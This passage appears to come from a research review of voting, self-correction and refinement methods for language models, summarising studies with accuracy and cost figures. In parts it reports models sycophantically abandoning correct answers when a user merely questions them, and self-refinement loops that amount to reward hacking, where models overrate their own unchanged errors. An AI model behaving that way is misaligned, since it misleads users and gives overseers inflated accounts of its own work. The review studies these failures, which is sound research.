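With reasoning on, the model made fewer mistakes but was more likely to repeat them. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern on all five tests. The questions that a reasoning model still gets wrong might be those with one tempting wrong answer, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions where both modes produced at least two errors. Reasoning still increased repetition in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, and both models come from one family, so the main evidence is that all the results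 go in the same direction.

On MATH-500, voting raised accuracy less for reasoning models than for others, but both groups achieved about the same share of their possible improvement. Going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points for four reasoning models and 3.5 points for four others. The reasoning models had less room to improve because they already solved about 95% or more of the problems with one sample. Qwen3-8B rose from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning, which is 31% of the possible improvement, and from 84.4% to 89.4% without it, which is 32%. On average, the four reasoning models achieved 25.0% of the possible improvement and the four others achieved 24.9%. On the other four tests, the reasoning models achieved more of it, 16.3% compared with 9.1%.

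Althoubi explains this by two effects that roughly cancel. Repeated errors are harder to outvote, but there are fewer questions on which a wrong answer can win the vote. Averaged over both Qwen3 models and all five tests, the share of questions with fewer than half of the samples right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The harm from repeated errors is less certain. When some samples were right but most were wrong, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but this difference could easily be chance.

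Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the votes, based on signals such as the length of the reasoning chain and the model's confidence, with eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations showed a statistically significant improvement over a plain vote after correcting for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. This fits the earlier finding by Taubenfeld and colleagues that weights mainly reduce the number of samples needed. Althoubi did not test methods that discard low-confidence chains.

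Althoubi also proposes that repeated errors explain why agreement failed as a signal in Bahuguna's tests. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Bahuguna's models had no reasoning mode. In Althoubi's data, agreement distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better with reasoning off, but it was still useful with reasoning on.

### Deciding for each question whether to vote

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, calculated how much a user would gain from knowing in advance when to vote. They compared a greedy answer with a vote of five on grade-school and competition mathematics. Let $g$ be the accuracy of the greedy answer, $y$ the share of questions on which voting turns a wrong answer into a right one, and $h$ the share on which it does the reverse. Then

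$$\text{always voting} = g + y - h, \qquad \text{perfect gate} = g + y$$

A gate is a rule for deciding when to vote. A perfect gate would vote only when voting corrects the answer, and it would be more accurate than always voting by exactly $h$, which was between 3% and 10.5% in these tests.

The perfect gate also saves computation, because it generates one answer for most questions. If voting helps on 10% of questions, the average is $1 + 4 \times 0.1 = 1.4$ answers per question instead of five. Across all the tests, this gate reached 109% to 174% of the accuracy of always voting, with 23% to 30% of the computation.

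It is only a theoretical limit, since it requires knowing which answer is right. Yang and colleagues also built practical gates that use information from the greedy attempt, such as the model's confidence. In most cases, the gates also use features of the question, such as its length. The researchers set each gate to skip as many votes as possible while keeping at least 98% of the accuracy of always voting. The table combines the two sets of problems and shows the average number of answers generated per question in brackets. The 4-bit versions store the weights less precisely to save memory.

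| Model | Greedy answer | Always voting | Perfect gate | Practical gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 16-bit | 28.5% (1) | 30.0% (5) | 37.5% (1.36) | 29.4% (1.56) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 4-bit | 16.5% (1) | 17.0% (5) | 24.8% (1.33) | 16.8% (1.03) |
| Gemma-3-1B, 16-bit | 30.0% (1) | 36.3% (5) | 40.0% (1.40) | 35.8% (3.21) |
| Gemma-3-1B, 4-bit | 12.5% (1) | 14.8% (5) | 18.5% (1.24) | 14.5% (2.68) |

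The practical gates removed 36% to 79% of the computation but captured none of the extra accuracy. For the 4-bit Qwen model, the gate skipped 99% of the votes and almost always returned the greedy answer. The accuracy estimates are also uncertain. With a different selection of questions, a gate that kept about 98% of the accuracy of always voting could plausibly have kept as little as 76% to 86%.

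Probably no real gate could do as well as the perfect gate. The researchers took only one vote per question, and a vote of five can change from one run to the next. The perfect gate gains whenever the vote happens to be right and avoids the loss whenever it happens to be wrong, although no signal could predict this luck. Bahuguna's method largely avoids the problem by averaging over many possible votes.

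Another method is to take the vote and then look for evidence against the winning answer. Ma and Zhang generated eight further responses and changed the answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. Further reasoning by the same model changed very few answers. When the responses were instead programs that the model wrote and a computer ran, a threshold of six out of eight corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. A more accurate second model corrected up to 9 per 100, but combining the two models was no better than using the second alone.

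### Does voting still raise average accuracy?

A defender of voting can reply that users care about average accuracy, which voting usually raises. Bahuguna's two models gained 2.7 and 4.0 points on GPQA Diamond, and voting improved accuracy for all eight of Althoubi's models on MATH-500. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it helped in seven of eight combinations of model and problem set. The exception was the 4-bit Qwen model, whose accuracy on competition problems fell from 12.5% to 9.5%. *Best-of-∞* (2025) also finds that accuracy rises with the number of votes, with a few exceptions.

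But accuracy that rises with a few votes may not keep rising with many. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) analyses how a mixture of easy and hard questions can make average accuracy rise and then fall. Suppose a model answers a test of yes-or-no questions, and is right in 80% of samples on half of them and 45% on the other half. Average accuracy is 62.5% with one sample, 67.4% with five and 67.1% with 15, but about 58% with 101. Accuracy on the easy questions quickly approaches 100%, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. GPQA Diamond had such a mixture for Bahuguna's models, but their average accuracy did not fall noticeably with up to 64 votes.

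Voting over only a few samples can also lower average accuracy. On questions about video, *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports 77.4% for a vote of three Gemini runs and 78.5% for a single call. The runs often misread a scene in the same way, for example by counting one person twice. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports a 3.7% fall for Claude Opus 4.5 and suggests that the model second-guesses itself when it has to reason several times. This explanation is doubtful if the samples were independent, because none of them could then influence another.

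### Would more samples or larger models solve the problem?

A defender of voting can also object that these votes were too small, since Yang and colleagues took five samples and Althoubi eight. The objection is reasonable for Yang and colleagues' results. In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the winner had at most two of the five votes, and the right answer was often among the others. Larger votes would correct some of these mistakes, but only where the right answer is the one the model gives most often. The objection doesn't apply to Bahuguna, who used 64 samples. In most of the cases where voting did harm in that study, more samples would make the results slightly worse.

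The size of the models is a greater limitation. Yang and colleagues tested models with at most a billion weights, Bahuguna's had 7 and 8 billion, and Althoubi's had up to 32 billion. Larger models make fewer mistakes, so voting should backfire on fewer questions, but they may still repeat their remaining mistakes in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that such errors stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow.

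The available results suggest that voting has little effect on frontier models in either direction. Ku took five samples per question and found no meaningful effect on law school admission questions, where the models already made few mistakes. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested voting over three runs of agents on harder questions. GPT-5's score rose from 79.6% to 80.1%, and all four models gained between 0 and 2 points. The share of errors that were consistent across runs was 61% for Claude and 25% for Llama, which benefited most from voting.

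### Declining to answer when the samples disagree

Even where voting hardly improves accuracy, a low vote share can be a reason not to answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, accuracy rose to 87% or 88% for three of the four models when they answered only if all three runs agreed. GPT-5 reached 88.1%, but it answered only 55% of the questions. Holding back answers this way is useful if someone else can answer the other 45%.

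Self-consistency cannot remove errors on which the samples agree. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from finance exams and financial tables. It compared the answer to each question with the answers to three altered versions, such as paraphrases or translations. Discarding the inconsistent answers, about 10% of the total, lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But 60% of the original errors were among the answers that remained. A second model would miss many of these too, because the two models shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as chance would predict. The study measured consistency across altered questions, so the figures could differ for repeated samples of one question.

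*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that when at least 80% of 50 samples from GPT-4.1 agreed on a GPQA Diamond question, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. That test did not ask GPT-4.1 for a chain of thought. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the error rate at the same level of agreement fell from 39% without a chain of thought to 28% with one. In a small check with 48 questions and ten samples each, this error rate was 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

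A vote share high enough to justify accepting one model's answer may be too low for another's. A user who wants to abstain when agreement is low first needs to test the model on questions with known answers, to learn how reliable each level of agreement is. Using agreement to decide when to stop sampling is safer. In the GPT-4.1 experiments, stopping once a consensus had formed reduced the number of samples by 60% without increasing errors.

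### What would settle the question for frontier models

A convincing test would use questions that have reliable answers and are hard enough that a frontier model gets many of them wrong. For each question, it would take at least 64 samples and report the accuracy of one sample and of the vote, as Bahuguna did. It would also use one set of questions to choose a rule for voting or abstaining, and another set to test that rule. The frontier studies described here took only a few samples, used questions that the models found easy, or measured consistency in another way.

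Cost is one reason for the gap. Bahuguna tried to add three reasoning models through paid online services but could not afford a fair comparison. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, used its entire 4,096-token limit on reasoning and produced no answers. In Althoubi's tests, Qwen3-8B wrote about 9,500 tokens per answer on GPQA Diamond. At that length, 64 samples for each of the 198 questions would take about 120 million tokens.

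## Can a model find and repair its own mistakes?

A vote cannot remove an error that most of the samples share. Revision might, because the model examines a finished answer instead of writing another one. But the model must be able to detect that the answer is wrong, locate the error, and fix it.

Noticing a wrong answer and locating a wrong step are different skills. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Google's PaLM 2 had to alphabetize "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step dropped "hypochlorite" from the list, yet its final answer had all four words in the right order. Someone who checked only the answer would miss the mistake, and someone who found it in the steps might reject a correct answer.

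### Correction without outside help

Early reports suggested that self-correction worked for reasoning as well as for style. Huang, Chen and colleagues challenged this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which the model gets no outside information on whether its first answer was right.

The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. The researchers used GSM8K, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge called CommonSenseQA, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. In earlier studies with these tests, the program had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. The table shows accuracy with and without this help:

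| Model and test | First answer | Up to two rounds, with the answer key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
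| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

With the answer key, the loop could change only wrong answers, so even random guessing would have produced large gains. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that replaced each rejected answer with a random remaining option would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers.

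Without the answer key, accuracy after two rounds was lower in every row. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer about three quarters of the time. When it did change an answer, it more often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

The prompt may have caused some of the drop in accuracy, because telling GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried three other prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, including one with an instruction to assume that the answer could be right or wrong. Accuracy still fell every time, and Llama-2 did much worse after two rounds with all three. But GPT-4-Turbo's smallest fall on GSM8K, from 91.5% to 91.0%, was a single question out of 200. For that model, the results are stronger evidence that unaided review didn't help than that it did harm.

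Huang and colleagues also compared voting with debate, in which three copies of ChatGPT answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A single answer was right on 76.7% of GSM8K problems. Two rounds of debate, which took nine responses, raised this to 83.0%, while a vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. A vote over only three reached 82.5%, so the debate's last six responses added only half a percentage point. They conclude that debate works much as voting does, by finding an answer that several attempts agree on.

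One explanation for why self-correction fails is that a well-trained model already gives about the best answer it can to the original prompt. Asking it to review that answer adds no information about the question, and may steer it towards an answer that suits the review request instead. Self-correction could still work if a model is better at checking solutions than at finding them, but whether it is better is a separate empirical question.

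### Finding the mistake is the harder part

Tyen and colleagues tested separately whether models can find a mistake and whether they can repair it. They collected 2,186 chains of thought by PaLM 2 on five kinds of task, such as sorting words, multistep arithmetic and keeping track of objects that people swap. For four of the tasks, people without special expertise marked the first wrong step in each chain and agreed almost perfectly with each other. A program did most of the marking for the fifth task, which was to close a series of brackets in the right order.

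Language models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of five, correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, in 52.9% of the chains. GPT-4-Turbo managed 48.3%, and none of the others exceeded 25%. Noticing that the final answer was wrong was hardly easier. GPT-4 averaged an F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, of about 82 when it checked the chains step by step. Calling every answer wrong would score 78, since about 85% of the answers were wrong.

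When the researchers asked about each step separately, instead of asking once about the whole chain, the models found more errors but were less likely to recognise a chain without mistakes. For example, a model that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps will flag about 40% of error-free ten-step chains.

To test repair by itself, the researchers used the marked locations. The program kept the chain up to the first wrong step, had PaLM 2 write a different version of that step, and let it continue from there. For comparison, they also restarted chains from a random step:

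| Task | Wrong answers fixed: true location | Wrong answers fixed: random location | Right answers broken: true location | Right answers broken: random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

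Using the error's location produced between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many repairs. The paper's title still somewhat overstates the result, since more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task. However, PaLM 2 only got another try at the location of the error. Its prompt didn't explain the error or mention that there had been one, so a good explanation might have helped it further.

Because the procedure also made some right answers wrong, it could still lower the accuracy of a model that was already accurate. On the object-tracking task, it would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower another's from 99% to 92.8%. By the formula given earlier for repeated rounds of revision, the break-even accuracy is about 87%. These figures are rough because the researchers had only 45 chains with right answers for this task.

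A separate detector could locate the errors when nobody has marked them. In simulations, the model fixed more answers than it spoiled on most tasks once the detector was right about 60% to 70% of the time. Tyen and colleagues trained a small version of PaLM 2 to find errors on four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each task. It was more accurate than the large version without this training on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy never exceeded 38%.

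### Changing an answer because someone questions it

A request to review an answer can also make a model abandon it for no good reason. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues measured this in the FlipFlop experiment (*Are You Sure?*, 2023). After a model answered a classification question, a program challenged the answer without offering any evidence and recorded whether the model changed it. Across 67,640 conversations, ten models of the time changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points.

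The wording made a large difference. When asked "Are you sure?", the models changed 27% of their answers and their scores fell by 8 points. Adding "I don't think so" before the question raised these figures to 57% and 23 points. Telling the models that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong had almost the same effect. This looks more like deference to the user, which researchers call sycophancy, than a second attempt at the problem.

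Every model was more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 abandoned 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But its first answers were right 88% of the time, so per 100 questions it abandoned about nine right answers and three or four wrong ones. A model can therefore have some ability to notice its mistakes and still lose accuracy when it changes its answers. Fine-tuning a small model, Mistral-7B, on artificial conversations of this kind reduced the loss of accuracy by 60%.

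### The conditions under which correction worked

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed research published up to May 2024. They found no major study in which a model corrected itself on general tasks by prompting alone and under fair conditions. They consider a test fair if it starts from the best first answer the model could have given with the same resources. For example, a model that searches the web to correct an answer should also search before writing its first draft. This doesn't apply to running code, because there is nothing to run until the model has written a program.

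Many positive results did not meet this standard. Some studies used the answer key, and others did not properly ask for something until the revision. For example, Constitutional AI's first prompts did not request harmless answers. The review also found weak or wrong instructions or examples in Self-Refine's first prompts for mathematics, coding and dialogue. The dialogue prompt did list the qualities the judges looked for, but the reviewers still did not consider that comparison fair.

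Huang and colleagues had already shown how much the first prompt can matter. They repeated the Self-Refine task of writing a text with 20 to 30 given words, which had seemed to be good evidence that checking is easier than writing. The original prompt did not clearly state that the model had to use all the words, and refinement raised GPT-3.5's coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added an instruction to include every word, the first draft covered 81.8%, and refinement lowered this to 75.1%.

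According to Kamoi and colleagues, a model can correct itself through prompting alone when an answer is much easier to check than to produce. If a model has to name politicians born in New York, it can check each name with a separate question. In the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from four given numbers, checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic. But a model may check badly even when checking is easy. GPT-3.5 made its sentences worse when it reviewed them, even though a simple program can find every missing word in a sentence.

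Models could also correct their mistakes when they had reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running a program, or after fine-tuning on a large set of examples. Many of the methods that trained models to write feedback used more than 100,000 examples. SCoRe, published a few months after the review, used reinforcement learning instead.

### Does the critique do the work?

If a better first prompt can replace a round of revision, the critique may not be what improves the answer. The largest models in Constitutional AI revised about as well without critiques as with them. *RL4F* cites a similar result from Saunders and colleagues (2022), whose largest model did better when it rewrote its answers directly than when it criticised them first. The suggested reason is that a larger model has more difficulty criticising its own answers, presumably because they no longer contain obvious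 mistakes.

In *Improving Preference Alignment of LLM with Inference-Free Self-Refinement*, Ma, Tian and colleagues (2025) also removed the first draft. They found that a fixed instruction to give a refined answer made the model's output fit people's preferences better, even with no critique and nothing to revise. Including this instruction in preference training, along with a sample response built from the preference data, improved results by more than 10%. For style and tone, some of the benefit of a refinement loop may therefore be available in a single pass. The critique can still matter, since ChatGPT did better with specific feedback than with generic feedback on Self-Refine's sentiment task.

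Another model's critique could add something that the writer's own review lacks, even if the critic is the weaker of the two. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a strong model answer a question, a weaker one criticise the answer, and the strong one revise it. On GPQA Diamond and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the strong model was Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, and its critic had 3.8 billion. On 60 AIME problems, they used Qwen3 models with 8 and 1.7 billion. With more than one answer, the figures are pass@k:

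| Test | One answer | One revised answer | 16 answers | 8 revised answers | 16 revised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

The paper compares equal numbers of final answers, but each revised answer takes two responses from the strong model and one from the critic, so comparing eight revised answers with 16 ordinary ones is fairer. In that comparison, with critiques the model still scored 10 points higher on IFEval and 2.5 points higher on GPQA Diamond, but it solved one fewer problem on AIME.

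Jin and colleagues then tested whether the quality of the critique mattered, by using one critique for all 16 answers to a question. Where possible, they used a critique that had earlier led the model to fix a wrong answer in one condition, and one that had led it to spoil a right answer in the other. On GPQA Diamond, pass@16 was 92.4% with the helpful critiques. With the harmful ones it was 83.3%, slightly below the score without a critique. On IFEval, even the harmful critiques gave 88.0%, about 10 points more than ordinary sampling. Most of the gain on IFEval may therefore come from rewriting a draft rather than from the critic's advice. The paper does not include a comparison with revisions made without a critique, which would have tested this directly.

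The researchers also trained the strong model to do without the critic. They used the same kind of self-distillation as Hübotter and colleagues, with the weak model's critique as the teacher's extra context. Phi-4's single-answer accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. In a separate experiment on science questions, the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

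Jin and colleagues present the method as a way to supervise models on tasks too hard for the supervisor to judge. But they trained only on critiques that led to a correct revision, which requires some way to recognise a correct answer. The experiment doesn't show that weak critiques would be good enough without this filter.

### When the model scores its own revisions

A refinement loop also has to decide whether each revision is an improvement. If the model makes this decision, the loop will keep whatever the model overrates. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, call this tendency self-bias and measure it as

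$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i\big)$$

where $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the score the model gives to its own text $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the score the text deserves according to a person or an independent measure. A bias above zero means that the model overrates its work on average.

The researchers tested six models on translation, writing with given words, and mathematics, with up to ten rounds of refinement. The program accepted a revision only if the model gave it a higher score than the previous version. A perfect translation scored 0. Each minor error subtracted one point and each major error subtracted five, down to a minimum of −25.

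In one example, GPT-4 was asked to translate a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. It wrote about "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" instead. GPT-4 and a human rater both scored this translation −11. After two revisions, it still described four rats that had developed diabetes, and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

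A graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models before and after ten rounds of self-refinement, and found no measurable improvement. Meanwhile, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. The check was small, with one rater and one language, but an automatic comparison with reference translations led to the same conclusion. Another automatic measure showed that the texts did become more fluent and easier to understand. Greater fluency is useful when polishing an email, but it can make errors in a translation harder to spot.

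The loop produces a form of reward hacking without any training, because the program keeps searching for higher-scoring text and some text scores well only because the model's scoring is wrong. Suppose ten versions of a translation are equally good, and the model's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest-scoring version will look about 4.6 points better than it is.

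Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when models chose the best of several samples by their own scores. Llama-2-7B overrated its translations by 8.8 points with a single sample and by 20.9 points when it chose from 32. The models also seemed to favour their own style. When they paraphrased another system's translations, the quality fell, but they treated the new versions as improvements.

Self-bias can also be a problem for a model that makes few mistakes. When asked to write text using a given set of words, GPT-4 included every word on its first attempt in about 40% of cases, compared with about 2% for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 overrated its early attempts more than GPT-3.5 did, because it often failed to notice when only a few words were missing.

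Accurate outside feedback greatly reduced the bias and improved the translations. The researchers used InstructScore, an evaluation model with access to the correct translation. Its feedback gave the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. The human rater's score for GPT-4's sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. As in the experiments with PaLM 2, the model could repair errors once something else had found them. Larger models may also be less prone to self-bias. The bias of the 70-billion-weight Llama-2 levelled off after about five rounds, while that of the two smaller versions kept growing.

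### Repeating a mistake after a warning

Even an accurate warning does not always lead to a repair. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. The models had to write four puzzles at a time without copying or lightly changing any from the published tests.

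Three language models judged the puzzles, and a puzzle failed if any of them found a broken rule. The model that had written it then explained the failure, wrote advice for the next attempt, and tried again with that advice in its prompt. The average share of valid puzzles rose from 23% to 44%. It rose from 29% to 60% when the models could adapt existing trick questions, but only from 17% to 28% when they had to invent new ones.

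Much of this gain may have come from trying again. A retry without any reflection did about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, and only a full explanation of the failure did better. When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85.4% of the time. Some kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would give 74.7%, but a model that had understood the first failure should have repeated it less often than chance.

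In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini proposed a well-known puzzle about a patch of lily pads, reasoning that it was not part of the Cognitive Reflection Test, although it is one of the test's standard questions. On the second attempt, o4-mini proposed the same puzzle with the same justification. Weatherhead and colleagues point out that models can list the original questions when asked, so o4-mini probably failed to use that knowledge at the right moment.

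The judging models agreed only moderately with human raters, and puzzle-writing is an unusual task, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than the others. But the newest models tested date from 2025, and it is unclear how far this result applies to the stronger reasoning models released since.

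## What does each method buy for the same tokens and the same wait?

Much of the gain in the puzzle-writing experiments by Weatherhead and colleagues may have come simply from trying again. Most tests of self-refinement leave the same possibility open, because they compare a refinement loop with a single answer. The loop uses several times as much computation, which a user could instead use to generate more answers and take a vote.

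### Comparing at equal cost

Suppose a model needs 300 tokens to answer a question and 100 to criticise an answer. Three rounds of refinement take seven calls, one for the draft, three for critiques and three for revisions. The model writes 1,500 tokens in total, enough for five separate answers. The fair test is therefore whether the last revision is right more often than a vote among five answers.

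The model also has to read its prompts. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, measured cost in three ways: the number of calls, the total number of tokens read and written, and the price

$$c = \alpha_1 n_I + \alpha_2 n_O$$

where $n_I$ is the number of tokens read, $n_O$ the number written, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ their prices. When a model samples several answers to one prompt, they count the prompt only once. A loop has to send earlier drafts and critiques back to the model.

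If the question above is 100 tokens long, voting reads 100 tokens. In Self-Refine, each critique prompt contains the question and the current draft, which total 400 tokens. Each revision prompt contains the question and all the drafts and critiques so far, which total 500 tokens in the first round, 900 in the second and 1,300 in the third. Including the first call, the loop reads 4,000 tokens, not counting instructions and examples. In August 2023, OpenAI charged 3 cents per thousand tokens read by GPT-4 and 6 cents per thousand written. At those prices, the vote of five would have cost 9.3 cents and the loop 21 cents, which would have paid for a vote of 11.

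Prompt caching reduces this difference. A provider can store its calculations for a piece of text and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text. This works best when the loop is one growing conversation, because each prompt then begins with the previous one. It helps less when the critique and revision prompts begin with different examples, as they do in Self-Refine. Caching does not reduce the number of tokens the model writes.

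### Voting against debate, Reflexion and tree search

Wang and colleagues compared seven prompting methods, mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 100 questions from each of five datasets. They allowed at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. This was enough for a vote among 20 answers, a three-round debate among six copies of the model, or ten Reflexion attempts with nine reflections between them.

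Voting generally did better than debate and Reflexion on four of the datasets and about as well on HotpotQA. The first round of a debate is the same as a vote among six separate samples, because the copies haven't yet read one another's answers. After that, accuracy rose more slowly with more rounds of debate than with more separate samples. The copies' answers became more alike in each round, and each round used more tokens because every copy had to read the others' work.

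Reflexion beat voting by a wide margin with an answer key determining when to stop, but without the key the model had to recognise its own mistakes. In a separate test on GSM8K, GPT-4 accepted 99% of its right answers and 84% of its wrong ones. On the harder MATH problems, it accepted 91% of its right answers and 54% of its wrong ones.

The main exception was Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes several possible next steps, rates them and continues from the best. With GPT-4, it easily outperformed voting on the Game of 24, where more votes soon stopped helping. It solved 76% of 100 puzzles for a total of $159.87. When GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 rated them, the cost fell to $33.53 and the method still solved 72%. But when GPT-3.5 both proposed and rated the steps, the method did worse than voting.

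These results are from models released in 2023, and Wang and colleagues did not report confidence intervals. With only 100 questions per dataset, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### When revising in sequence did better

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found conditions under which revision beat separate sampling. They fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its answers to MATH problems without writing critiques of them. To make the training examples, they sampled 64 answers to each question and placed up to four wrong ones before a right one. They favoured wrong answers that resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to edit its work instead of starting again.

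The trained model then wrote a series of answers, each after seeing up to four previous ones. Accuracy improved gradually along the series, but the model turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones at the next step. The researchers therefore chose an answer from the whole series, either by voting or with a trained verifier. With both methods, a series of revisions did slightly better than the same number of independent answers.

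They also divided the 500 test questions into five groups by difficulty, based on how often the model solved them. With 128 answers per question, the model was most accurate on easier questions when it produced all 128 as one series of revisions, and on harder questions when it split them into several separate series. This is probably because a first answer to an easy question often needs only a small correction, while a first answer to a hard one may take the wrong approach.

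Choosing the best mixture for each level of difficulty gave better results with 64 answers than ordinary best-of-N did with 256. But Snell and colleagues estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per question and did not count the compute those samples used. The method would save compute only if estimating difficulty took much less of it. They also gave the model special training because they considered prompting alone largely ineffective for correcting mathematical reasoning. Their results therefore support using a trained reviser, but leave open whether an ordinary model should use its tokens on a refinement loop.

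### A statistical test at equal cost

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. No method had access to the correct answers.

For each question, the model wrote 16 separate chains of thought. Mirzaei repeatedly drew smaller groups from these 16 to estimate the accuracy and average token use of votes of different sizes. This gave a curve of accuracy against tokens written, so any other method can be compared with voting at the same number of tokens. For example, Self-Refine with the 7-billion-parameter model used 1,374 tokens per GSM8K question, about as many as 4.8 chains, so Mirzaei compared its score with a point on the curve between votes of four and six chains.

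On the two smaller models, Mirzaei tested seven methods:

- one greedy chain of thought
- Plan-and-Solve, which asks for a plan before the solution
- Self-Refine with three rounds
- Reflexion, which retries only if the model judges its answer wrong
- a version of Reflexion that always retries
- best-of-8, with the model choosing among its own samples
- a debate among three copies

The largest model was tested on four of these, which makes 36 comparisons in all.

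Every comparison was paired, using the difference between the two methods on the same questions. To estimate the uncertainty, a program resampled the questions with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. Mirzaei then corrected for the number of methods tested, because when several are tested, one may look unusually good or bad by chance.

No method did significantly better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons with an equal budget. In ten of them, the method did significantly worse after correction for multiple comparisons within each combination of model and dataset. Two of the ten remained significant when the correction covered all 36 comparisons. Both were on MATH-500, where best-of-8 with the 3-billion-weight model scored 14.1 points below voting and forced Reflexion with the 7-billion-weight model scored 10.1 points below.

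All ten significant losses came from Self-Refine, forced Reflexion or best-of-8, the three methods in which the model always judges or rewrites its own work. These methods scored below voting in all 18 of their comparisons. The full results for Self-Refine were:

| Model and test | One greedy chain | Self-Refine | Tokens for Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
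| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 1,784 | 78.3% | −6.3 (−11.5 to −1.2) |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 3,467 | 53.6% | −6.3 (−11.8 to −0.8) |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 1,436 | 88.1% | −4.7 (−8.5 to −1.3) |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 2,705 | 63.7% | −5.1 (−10.5 to +0.1) |
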